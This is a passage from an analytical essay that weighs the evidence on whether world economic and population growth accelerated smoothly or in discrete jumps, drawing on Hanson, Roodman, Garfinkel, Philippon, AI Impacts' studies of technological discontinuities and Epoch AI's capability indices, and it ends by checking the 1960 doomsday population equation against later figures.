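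Hanson used the adjusted series, which makes the industrial jump look larger. Without the adjustment, the 37-fold growth in world output he reports for the 20th century falls to 19-fold, and the average doubling time for the century rises from 19 years to 24. When De Long reprinted his paper at Equitable Growth (2014), he wrote that it needed updating because his thinking on many of the issues had changed.

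### Garfinkel's search for better evidence

Garfinkel examined whether growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution, as Kremer's model requires. He reviewed the standard world series, population figures for China, and several archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not analysed. He fitted an equation like Kremer's to world population up to 1700 and got a scale exponent between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes steady exponential growth and excludes Kremer's value of 1, but Garfinkel put little weight on it because the data were poor.

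He concluded that growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. The best-grounded datasets were, if anything, slightly at odds with such a trend. Overall, he judged that we are in "a state of significant ignorance" about growth before modern times. Even fairly recent totals can be uncertain. He recalls that in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

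The archaeological datasets use counts of radiocarbon-dated samples in place of counts of people. Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of a piece of charcoal, bone or seed. A larger population lights more fires and leaves more rubbish. If a region has three times as many dated samples from 4000 BCE as from 5000 BCE, its population may have tripled.

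Old material also disappears, however. If a region's population never changes and 1% of the material still in the ground is lost every century, only about 60% is left after 5,000 years. The number of samples therefore rises towards the present as if the population were growing 0.01% a year. That is about a quarter of the growth rate in Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and about 30 times Hanson's average for foragers. Archaeologists correct for such losses, but any error in the assumed rate of loss causes an error in the estimated population growth.

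Uneven sampling can also distort population estimates. Archaeologists may pay for many dates from the first farming village in a valley but few from a later one whose age they already know from its pottery. The earlier period then looks like a population peak.

The hardest problem for this subject is that a change in how people lived can look like population growth. Farmers stay in one place, build houses and store grain, so each of them may leave more datable material than a forager. If the amount per person tripled over 500 years while the population stayed the same, the population would appear to grow by 0.22% a year, doubling every 315 years. Paul Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, raised this objection in the comments on Garfinkel's review. He expected not to trust radiocarbon dates to track growth while people were changing their way of life, which is when we most want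 to know about it.

The radiocarbon graphs typically show short bursts of rapid growth, which researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming in the region. If the bursts are real, they support a series of regional jumps more than a smooth worldwide acceleration. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon dates are almost useless for choosing between the two.

### Which comparisons survive

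Defenders of the long-run series reply that the errors are small compared with the changes. In Roodman's main series, world output grows about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, or more than 15 doublings, while an error of a factor of two is only one doubling. Kremer noted that a factor-of-two error in his population figure for 300,000 BCE would change the annual growth rate over the next 275,000 years by only 0.00025 percentage points. A 5% error in the population of 1600 would change the annual rate over the next 50 years by 0.1 points, 400 times as much.

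This is a good defence of the overall picture. It is less helpful for Hanson's ratios, because forager growth was so slow that 0.00025 points is more than half the rate in Kremer's table.

The figures can support a comparison between foraging and farming if it is limited to long averages. From Deevey's first figure to the atlas's 4 million in 10,000 BCE, population doubled about every 200,000 years. If the first figure is up to ten times too high or too low, the doubling time is between about 120,000 and 590,000 years. In the farming era up to the year 1, it was between about 1,350 and 2,450 years, depending on the starting population. Farming populations therefore grew at least 40 times as fast on average, unless the errors are larger than these.

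Other evidence suggests that farming raised growth, but the size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. Newberry cites skeletal and archaeological signs of higher birth rates, though higher death rates could have offset them. He also cites a genetic study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, who found that population growth after the invention of agriculture was about five times as fast as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. That is far below Hanson's factor of 250, mainly because the geneticists compared farmers with foragers whose populations were growing.

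Every combination of published estimates also shows population growth speeding up after 1500, but the size of the speed-up ranges from less than twofold to about 80-fold. The smallest comes from estimates of 170 million people in the year 1, 540 million in 1500 and 813 million in 1800, with which the doubling time falls from about 900 years to 510. With the combination that gives the largest, it falls from about 17,000 years to 210.

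Growth in the last century or so is much better measured. HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, gives the error in its population figures as 75% for the year 1, 25% for 1700, 5% for 1900 and 1% for 2000. The finding that growth sped up from farming to industry therefore holds, even if output rose 19-fold in the 20th century rather than 37-fold.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes that forecasts of explosive growth don't depend on past growth having accelerated smoothly. He considers the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit to smooth acceleration. If better data ruled it out, he would turn to Hanson's growth modes, which also imply a good chance of a dramatic acceleration this century.

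He is right that the large differences between eras would remain. But Hanson's dates and doubling times come from the same population figures, so bad data weaken both forecasts. Hanson's sharp transition to farming, around 4856 BCE, falls within the period whose population figures Garfinkel traced to one speculative paragraph. Whether farming economies then grew steadily or slowly accelerated depends largely on whether the world had 170 million or 255 million people in the year 1, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

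## Whether statistics can tell a jump from smooth acceleration

A series of jumps and one long acceleration would both produce slow growth long ago and fast growth now. Telling them apart therefore takes a statistical test, even with exact population figures, and every such test depends on assumptions about how real history departs from a model's curve.

### Why a good fit settles little

A model of population growth is testable only if it includes an assumption about the errors, the gaps between its curve and the population figures. It might assume, for instance, that each error is independent of the one before. Roodman pointed out, when discussing Garfinkel's essay, that without such an assumption any curve fits the data, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because every discrepancy can be counted as error. With the assumption, we can calculate the model's likelihood, which is the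 probability of the observed data under that model, and compare two models by dividing one likelihood by the other.

Serial correlation means that neighbouring errors resemble each other. If we fit a single exponential to a hyperbola, the data lie above the fitted curve at the start, below it in the middle and above it again at the end. Ten independent errors would all have the same sign only about once in 500 tries, so a long run of same-sign errors suggests the curve has the wrong shape, even if each error is small.

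Extra parameters, the numbers a model can adjust to match the data, also make a fit look better than it is. Under one common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, each extra parameter must multiply the likelihood by at least the square root of the number of data points, which is about seven for Hanson's 54 points. His sum of four exponentials would easily pass this test against the best hyperbola if the 54 errors were independent. But his model leaves out fluctuations lasting centuries, so neighbouring errors are correlated and the data provide far fewer than 54 independent pieces of evidence.

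A structural-break test checks whether a model's parameters changed at some date. It fits the model separately before and after each possible date, picks the date that reduces the errors most, and calculates how often a series with no break would produce as large an improvement. The result depends on what the test assumes about growth between breaks. In the earlier example of a hyperbola that reaches infinity after 200 years, growth rises smoothly from 0.5% a year to 2% over the first 150 years. A test that assumes constant growth on each side of a break would find one around year 107, with growth doubling from about 0.7% to 1.4%, even though the hyperbola's parameters never change.

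### Garfinkel, Christiano and Roodman

Garfinkel concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. In the comments, Paul Christiano largely accepted his criticism of the data but argued that if the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are worthless, we lose one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and should fall back on whichever view seemed more plausible beforehand. For him, that was continuously rising growth with a lot of random noise.

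His main reason is that three separate exponentials need more parameters. Suppose a theory is that growth jumped in some unspecified century between 10,000 BCE and 1800 CE. Its probability has to be divided evenly among 118 centuries. If the data fit a jump in only one of them, the theory's overall likelihood is less than 1% of the likelihood of a version that fixes the jump in that century.

Another commenter found this only mildly persuasive, because we know of specific events that could have caused the jumps. Christiano warned that with too many such explanations, history starts to look continuous again. He also suspected that people take the three-exponential model seriously only because of "growth folklore", the popular belief that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden. He argued that someone who distrusts folklore about ancient populations should not rely on folklore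 here.

The parameter argument is sound, but its strength depends on where the dates come from. Archaeologists and historians date the first farms and steam engines without using growth figures, so a theory that predicts jumps at those dates does not have to allow for a jump in any century. Hanson's fit gets only part of this advantage, because it has farming overtake foraging in about 4856 BCE, some 5,000 years after farming began.

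Christiano also argues that noise can produce apparent jumps. Garfinkel had shown that two joined exponentials fit many of the regional radiocarbon graphs. Christiano replied that the join came at a different date in each region and was explained by a different event each time. When he tried similar fits on simulated economies that grew continuously but randomly, the results looked much the same. A good fit to two joined exponentials is therefore weak evidence of a real switch.

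Christiano also thinks that the three-exponential model fits the period since 1500 terribly. This is true of a version with sharp switches, since growth rose over several centuries. Hanson had to add either an unexplained fourth mode or a transition lasting about 430 years. Christiano accepts that the recent slowdown in growth counts against smooth acceleration, but notes that it would surprise Hanson too. He also accepts that a jump makes sense in principle for farming, if the food people produced was growing faster than the food they found.

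Garfinkel thought the most likely alternative to a hyperbola was disorderly growth in each era below some rough maximum rate, rather than exponential growth. That may well be what happened, but it is hard to test because it predicts so little.

### Testing for B = 1 or for B above zero

Part of the disagreement was about which hypothesis Garfinkel had rejected. He mostly tested B = 1, whereas for Roodman the possibility of a singularity depends only on whether B is above zero. Garfinkel's range for population up to 1700 includes zero, but its upper end of about 0.5 falls within the usual margin of error around Roodman's estimate (about 0.45 to 0.65). The early data therefore count against Kremer's version of the theory but are consistent with both steady growth and a weaker feedback.

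Even a clearly positive B would not rule out jumps. Suppose an economy passes through three eras, growing 100-fold at a constant rate in each, and its growth rate rises tenfold at each switch. Size has no effect on growth within any era, so B is zero in all three. But if the data are evenly spread, the best straight line through a log-log plot of growth rate against size has a slope of about 0.44, which we could mistake for B. To tell these jumps from smooth acceleration, we need to know whether the growth rate rose within eras, and we have least reason to trust the figures for growth within eras.

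### The surprise of 1820

Roodman's model gives one direct test of the Industrial Revolution. He fitted it to world output from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and compared its predictions for 1820 with the actual figure, which was at the 95th percentile. The p-value was about 0.1, meaning that if the model were right, output would be at least this far from its prediction, in either direction, about one time in ten.

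A result like this should shift our views only a little. If a real jump would produce such a surprise half the time, seeing that surprise multiplies the odds of a jump relative to smooth growth by five. Someone who began by thinking smooth growth five times as likely as a jump would end up undecided. The test is also lenient, because the model lets random shocks accumulate over 120 years and so allows a wide range of outcomes. A p-value of 0.1 does not show that growth was smooth either.

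The next two figures in the series were also surprisingly high. If the errors were independent, three results in a row above the 90th percentile would happen by chance about one time in a thousand from any given starting point. The errors are not independent, which weakens the calculation but also suggests that the model is missing something that lasted for decades. Although he built the best-developed smooth model, he concluded that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

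The research group AI Impacts says in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) that it has not investigated the question and has no considered view. It made only a "very crude" check, plotting the doubling time of world output against the size of output on log scales. The Industrial Revolution was almost exactly on trend. But the three-era staircase would also follow a straight line on such a plot, apart from its steps, so a point near the line does not show whether growth got there smoothly or suddenly. AI Impacts says the answer matters because a sharp departure from earlier trends would mean that new technologies alone can sometimes change growth for the whole world.

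### A hyperbola that begins around 1700

Yakovenko's refit of world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 combines smooth acceleration with a jump. Yakovenko starts from the logistic equation, in which crowding slows growth, and reverses the sign so that numbers speed it up:

growth rate = (1/T) × (1 + N/N₀)

Here N is the population, and T and N₀ are constants. While N is far below N₀, growth is nearly exponential. When N is far above N₀, the growth rate is nearly proportional to population, and the curve is hyperbolic. One equation can therefore describe a gradual shift from exponential to hyperbolic growth, without a jump.

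But no single pair of constants fits the whole record. Up to about 1700, the best-fitting values are 2,800 years for T and 390 million people for N₀. If growth had continued on that curve, the world would now have about 800 million people. From 1700 to 2000, the best-fitting values are 593 years and 443 million. The two curves cross in 1693, at a population of 580 million. At that point the first curve gives growth of about 0.09% a year and the second about 0.39%, so the doubling time falls from roughly 780 years to 180. After 2000, population falls below the second curve, and Yakovenko needs another formula for the slowdown.

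If the switch was real, neither Hanson's model nor Roodman's is right. Growth would have accelerated smoothly before and after a jump, whereas Hanson's model assumes steady growth within each era and Roodman's assumes a single feedback throughout.

However, Yakovenko aimed to capture the main features of the data and does not model the errors, so the fit cannot show how likely a single curve with random shocks would be to produce a bend like the one around 1700. The bend is instantaneous only because he joins two curves, and a transition lasting a century might fit just as well. The nearly exponential growth before 3000 BCE is even weaker evidence, because the early figures may come from a rule of thumb.

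### How the assumed law moves the breaks

Philippon (2023) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity grows by a constant amount each year, rather than by the roughly constant percentage that economists normally assume. He measures total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. With US productivity in 1947 set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% once productivity had doubled. Constant gains correspond to a B of −1 in the power-law equation for growth, so the percentage growth rate falls as the economy gets larger.

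For earlier centuries, Philippon uses income per person in the UK, and he finds that the yearly gain rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If productivity in 1930 counts as 1, his figures imply the following growth rates:

| Period | Yearly gain | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.001 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.005 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.042 | about 4% | 0.9% |

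Percentage growth jumps at each break and then fades. Economists who assume it is constant have to explain why US productivity growth has slowed since the 1970s. Philippon sees no slowdown to explain, because the yearly gain in absolute terms has hardly changed.

Philippon's evidence is stronger for the last of his three breaks than for the first two. A formal test on US data finds a break in 1933, but he dates the earlier ones less formally, and an earlier version of the paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022), put them in the late 1600s and early 1800s. His UK series also assumes that people always worked the same hours, although he cites evidence that a longer working year contributed to growth after 1770. Bouscasse and colleagues, who assumed percentage growth and used wages instead of income, date the start of English productivity growth to 1600.

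The size of the 1930 break is also doubtful. Philippon switches from British to American figures in that year, and the yearly gain rises ninefold. In the American series alone, the gain rises about three and a half times, from about 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale where 1890 is 1. The US data do show a break, but much of the ninefold jump comes from changing countries and measures.

The blog post *report likelihood ratios* responded to the first version by calculating how much the evidence should change our minds. US data since 1954 were about 50 times as likely under constant gains as under constant percentage growth. But nearly all of this difference arose because growth had become less volatile, which happens automatically in a model with constant gains. Once the blogger let volatility change over time in both models, the ratio fell to 1.56, which would leave a reader who began undecided only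 61% confident in constant gains.

For the long UK series, the blogger counted eleven parameters in Philippon's additive model: three dates, four yearly gains and four levels of volatility. This gave it a large advantage over an exponential with only two. When the blogger gave the exponential the same number of breaks, on Philippon's dates, it was 3,742 times as likely as the additive model. The blogger did not trust that figure, because an error in the code was more probable than such extreme odds. Still, the UK data do not seem to favour constant gains when both models have the same number of breaks.

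*Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) provides a stronger test by comparing additive and exponential models on ten-year forecasts of US productivity from 1890 to 2022. The trend behind each forecast is estimated using only earlier data. The additive model's average squared error is less than half the exponential model's. The data up to 1960 are inconclusive, but the additive model is clearly ahead by the 1980s, and it remains ahead when both models allow volatility to change at three dates. It also does better in nearly all of the 23 countries in the study.

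These results are compatible with the blogger's. The blogger compared predictions one year ahead, where constant gains and constant percentage growth give almost the same answer. Over ten years, errors in the trend have time to build up. But ten-year forecasts made in successive years overlap by nine years, so they are not independent evidence. Jones and colleagues give the evidence a quarter of its normal weight, partly because they think the standard formula overstates the precision. A weight of one tenth would be closer to the number of separate decades.

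They also estimated the breaks separately for each model. The additive model has one clear break, a rise in the 1930s, while in the exponential model growth steps up around the 1940s and back down in the 1950s or 1960s. The same American data therefore show either one lasting acceleration or a temporary boom, depending on whether growth between breaks is assumed to be additive or exponential.

Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, also doubt exponential growth after studying income per person in 18 rich economies from 1960 to 2013. But this research provides stronger evidence against strong curvature than for a straight line. Jones and colleagues accept that they could not rule out a gently bending curve. In the July 2026 version, they describe growth as "conditionally additive", which allows the yearly gain itself to change.

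This evidence shows that growth can slow within eras even if it accelerates greatly across them. Neither Hanson's steady modes nor a single smooth hyperbola has this pattern. However, the evidence doesn't directly test world output, which also rises when the population grows or people accumulate more capital.

### Why steps can still lead to a singularity

Even if the statistics favoured jumps, they would not rule out a singularity. Roodman notes that extending Hanson's reasoning beyond the next growth mode leads to a cascade of revolutions, with output reaching infinity at a finite date, even though growth within each mode is only exponential.

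Suppose each mode lasts for 7.6 doublings, as farming did in Hanson's fit, and each new mode is 60 times as fast as the last. Starting from today's doubling time of 15 years, the next mode would double every 13 weeks and last just under two years. The one after that would last less than two weeks, and the next a few hours. Infinitely many modes would fit into about two years. Physical limits would end the sequence long before that, as Hanson expects, but mathematically the durations have a finite sum because each is a fixed fraction of the last, as with successive doubling times on a hyperbola.

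This depends on the steps coming sooner each time. If a new mode arrived every 200 years, growth would still speed up without limit, but output would be finite at every date. Philippon suggests a model in which the chance of a new technological era beginning is fixed at no more than 1% a year. Growth is additive within an era, with a yearly gain proportional to productivity at the era's start, and multiplicative between eras. Because the chance of a new era never rises, we have no reason to expect the breaks to come closer together over time.

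Philippon's dates could support either pattern, because three breaks are too few to establish a rule for their timing. The gap between breaks shrank from 180 years to 100. If it had kept shrinking in the same proportion, the next break would have come around 1986 and the one after that around 2016, with infinitely many by 2055. The US productivity figures show no comparable break in the 1980s. But if the chance of a break were a constant 1% each year, there would be about a 40% chance of going 90 years without one, so the absence is unremarkable. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are over.

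### What data would separate the models

The predictions of the two models differ most clearly in the farming era. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, world population rose from about 4 million to nearly 600 million. Under smooth acceleration with a B of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen about 15-fold, while under a steady farming mode it should have stayed constant once farmers outnumbered foragers. Even rough population figures would show a difference this large, provided they were not based on assumptions about how populations grow, as those in the atlas by McEvedy and Jones were.

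Shorter periods are much less useful. Jones and colleagues calculate that at 2% growth, with 1% noise in the data, additive and exponential forecasts take about ten years to differ clearly. A similar calculation for ancient populations compares an exponential with a hyperbola with a B of 0.55, both starting at 0.07% growth a year. They take about 1,400 years to differ by 50%, which is twice a 25% error in the population figures. A better estimate for one or two medieval centuries would therefore do little to settle the question.

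Regional records could help more than another world total, which can hide jumps that happened at different times in different places. The best evidence for a jump would be several independent series, such as wages, energy use and population, all breaking at a date that researchers had chosen in advance. Christiano thought China's population was the only series in Garfinkel's review that could provide evidence on its own. He expected Roodman's model to fit it better than joined exponentials would, but he did not report running that comparison.

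Future data will distinguish between some of the models, but slowly. Philippon calculates that, with a constant population, US output in 2060 would be 1.6 to 2.6 times its 2020 level if productivity grows exponentially and 1.42 to 1.76 times if it grows additively. These ranges overlap, so if output is 1.7 times as large, forty more years of good data will not be enough to tell the two models apart.

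## How jumps in single technologies compare with jumps in world growth

World growth has sped up at most a few times, so there are few cases to compare. Single technologies have improved suddenly far more often, and their records are usually better than ancient population figures. AI Impacts collected such cases to help judge whether AI might advance suddenly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from ship size to the temperatures at which materials superconduct.

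### Years of progress that arrive at once

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it came:

jump in years = (new record − last record) / earlier progress per year − years since the last record

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. From 1826 to 1929, the longest span grew by about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken about 132 years at the old rate. Subtracting the two years since the 1929 record gives a jump of about 130 years of progress. If the earlier trend was exponential, the calculation uses logarithms of the records instead.

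According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggested cases by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs, but left out many of them for lack of data. Researchers judged for themselves whether each earlier trend was linear or exponential. Because they were looking for jumps, the results give a rough upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally.

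Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years. There were 88 such jumps, 39 of which exceeded a century. Many of the jumps came from trends too short or noisy for anyone to predict the next record with confidence. AI Impacts judged that only 14 of the jumps of more than a century were clear departures from an established trend, and ten events caused all 14. On average, these clear jumps supplied about 14% of the total progress in a trend, so most progress came outside them, even in trends chosen for their jumps.

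### The first nuclear weapons

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Gunpowder, which dates from around 800 CE, scores about 0.5. The best chemical explosive of 1942 scored 1.85, so the record had grown by about 0.115% a year and doubled every 605 years. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 scored about 4,500, which is 2,432 times the previous record. On an exponential trend, the jump is

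ln(2,432) / 0.001146 − 3 = about 6,800 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds this to seven thousand years. The number depends heavily on the fitted trend. If we assume explosives had improved by a constant amount each year, the same bomb came about 3.8 million years early. If we keep the exponential trend but leave out gunpowder, it still came more than 3,000 years early.

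The size of a jump also depends on what we measure. The bomb brought thousands of years of progress in how much destruction one aircraft could carry, but possibly none in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, another bomb of the same type cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if we include the cost of developing it. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. These figures are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but they show no sign of a jump by this measure.

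### How a slow trend inflates a jump

Of the first two telegraph cables to link Europe and North America, the second increased message speed by a larger factor but scores lower on this measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives the first cable, in 1858, a jump of 2,085 years, and the second, in 1866, a jump of 1,335 years. For the 140-character message that AI Impacts chose as its standard, the first cable was about 32 times as fast as the best ship, and the second was about 78 times as fast as the first. The second cable scores lower because the first had already made the trend much steeper.

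The Eiffel Tower shows the same effect. In 1889 it beat the record for the tallest structure ever built by about 131 metres. That record had risen by only 9 metres since 1311, so the jump equalled nearly 10,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Measured against the tallest existing freestanding structure at each date, the jump equalled 54 years of progress.

The argument over whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic also applies to shipbuilding. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and was about 400 years early if we expect linear or exponential growth. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which was heading for infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola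 removes most of the jump, but it would have been a terrible forecast of later ship sizes, because shipbuilders took about forty years to launch a larger ship.

### One bomb and one revolution in the same terms

We can apply both kinds of calculation to nuclear weapons and the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that the doubling time of world output had dropped suddenly from 900 years, Hanson's figure for the farming era, to 15 years, his figure for the industrial era. Output would then grow by the same factor in n years as it used to in 60n years, so AI Impacts' formula would give a jump of 59n years between two output figures n years apart.

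| | Explosive power per kilogram, 1942–45 | World output, farming to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time before | 605 years | 900 years |
| Doubling time after | about 3 months, for three years | 15 years, for decades |
| Increase in growth rate | about 2,300-fold | 60-fold |
| Jump in years | about 6,800 | 59 with yearly figures, 590 with one every ten years, 5,900 with one every century |

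The bomb was mainly a level jump, and expressing it as a growth rate makes it look like a far greater break than the Industrial Revolution. Such growth could not have lasted. If explosive power had kept doubling about every three months, within six years a bomb would have had to release more energy than its entire mass contains.

Converting in the other direction fails because a lasting rise in growth has no fixed size in years. Its size depends on how often the figures were recorded. The rise would also stop counting as a jump in later figures, since AI Impacts normally treats faster progress as the new trend from the third point onwards. The real Industrial Revolution was gradual, so it might not register as a jump in yearly figures.

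Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, growth in the land speed record sped up about 90-fold, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. Yet no new record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier records, because the new records came so close together.

### Jumps that do bring faster progress

Some technological jumps are more like changes of growth mode. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick look that needs checking. The printing press is probably the closest parallel to Hanson's modes. After its invention, the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, a lasting but only 2.4-fold increase in the growth rate.

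The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shares a mechanism with Hanson's theory. Aircraft had been improving faster than ships since 1903, but this did not affect the ocean-crossing record until an aircraft could fly the whole distance. By then it was about four times as fast as the best liner, and the jump was 351 years. Grace thinks someone who had watched both trends could have predicted a similar jump when missiles first had the range to cross the ocean.

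Hanson also expects a faster process to grow unnoticed inside a slower one. But a speed record depends only on the fastest vehicle, while world output is a sum across sectors. When a new sector overtakes the old one, total output grows faster, without the sudden leap that aircraft produced in the speed record. Transatlantic flight therefore supports his advice to look for small, fast-growing sectors, but it can't be used to estimate how fast the whole economy would grow afterwards.

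### Why the whole economy hardly moves

In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson observes that from 1950 to 2003 no particular technology "left much of a fingerprint" on world growth. Two of AI Impacts' ten events fall in that period. The intercontinental missile of 1957 was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic, and a ceramic superconductor of 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in the temperature at which materials superconduct. Neither produced an identifiable acceleration in world output.

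The main reason is arithmetic. If people go on spending the same share of their income on a product after it improves, total output is multiplied by

(improvement)^(share of spending)

A tenfold improvement in a sector with 1% of spending therefore raises output by 2.3%. Even a 2,432-fold improvement, as large as the bomb's, raises it by only 8%. If that improvement took 20 years to spread, it would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth during those years and nothing afterward, because it is a level jump. An addition that small is easy to miss when world growth varies by several points from year to year.

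Diminishing returns reduce the gain further. Hanson points out that computers had been doubling in power for their price every couple of years, but that someone using a word processor would notice only a small improvement from one generation to the next. In AI Impacts' data, jumps seem to be concentrated in such features, which matter less than what a product achieves overall. The 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends.

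New technologies also take time to become useful. Queen Victoria's 98-word message over the 1858 cable took about 16 hours to send, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), an engineer raised the voltage and destroyed the insulation after only 400 messages. Lasting service began eight years later. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015 in a broader measure, the amount of information a line can carry multiplied by the distance. People kept using other methods for at least sixty years after Eli Whitney introduced his cotton gin.

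Hanson's observation is good evidence that an impressive jump in one product seldom causes a jump in world growth. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that could do most kinds of work, since no such technology existed between 1950 and 2003. Technology may still have contributed substantially to growth after 1950, because many inventions together could have kept growth high while their separate effects overlapped too much to see individually.

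### Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

AI has no single natural measure like the length of a bridge. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

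Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks at the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit with two straight lines has a break on 8 April 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The data are consistent with a speed-up of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold and a break between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI compared this fit only with a single straight line, so progress may instead have accelerated smoothly.

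Epoch AI's next study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), addressed this by fitting eight curves, including a hyperbola, to four measures. It judged each curve by how well it predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two separate lines best described all three, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures.

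The fourth measure did not accelerate. It tests models that have only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. The other three mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can easily train models to do better. So even within AI, the break may be another case of fast improvement in one part of a larger whole.

In an update using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model. The new line started about 4.7 points above the old one, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. That gap is far too small to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard, but the lasting change in slope matters much more.

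According to Globaia, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index and includes unreleased models, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's results.

### From index points to economic growth

An index like Epoch AI's has no meaningful percentage growth rate. The record in June 2026 was about 162, so a gain of 14 points a year looks like 9% growth. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same record would be 62 and the growth rate 22%, with no change in the models themselves. For the same reason, the index has no doubling time to compare with the 15 years for world output.

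The ratio between the old and new slopes is more informative, because moving the zero or changing the size of a point does not affect it. If a point represents more ability at the top of the scale than at the bottom, a gradual acceleration can appear or disappear, but a sudden break cannot, because the scale is nearly the same just before and just after it. Epoch AI gives a 17-month range for the date of the break, so it is hard to tell whether the change was sudden or gradual. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also warns that progress is outpacing the tests designed to measure it.

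METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem because it measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Its doubling time is therefore meaningful, and Epoch AI's first study found that its growth rate rose by about 40% in October 2024. But the length of a task doesn't measure its economic value, and a model that can do longer tasks adds nothing to output until people use it for work they would pay for.

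Economic growth also need not follow the shape of a capability curve. Hanson compares jobs to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. A steadily rising sea covers evenly sloping land gradually, but if many jobs lie on a plateau just above the water, a small rise floods them all. Steady progress on a capability index could therefore cause a sudden economic change. Doubling the index's pace could have little effect if the added ability were confined to tasks that make up a small share of the economy.

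## How the forecasts have fared

Several of these views included dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts. The best known is 13 November 2026, when the 1960 equation predicted that world population would become infinite. The United Nations' projection puts the population that day at about 8.3 billion.

### Population after 1960

The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

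| Year | 1960 equation, billions | UN estimate, billions | Actual compared with equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% above |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 12% above |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11% above |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% above |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 12% below |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 38% below |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 72% below |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 94% below |

For three decades the equation underestimated world population. In 1987, Umpleby titled a note for *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (*Papers on World Population*). A historian interviewed by Gibbs in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) says the equation started to become less accurate around 1993. Its curve overtook the real population at about that time.

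The growth rate fell behind the curve much earlier than the total did. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that world population growth peaked in the 1960s. In that decade, population grew by 2.0% a year, compared with 1.6% in the equation. Population grew slightly more slowly than the equation in the 1970s and much more slowly in the 1980s, at 1.8% a year compared with 2.4%. The total stayed above the curve until the 1990s only because it was already above it when growth slowed. A forecast of a total can therefore look accurate for about twenty years after the process behind it has changed.

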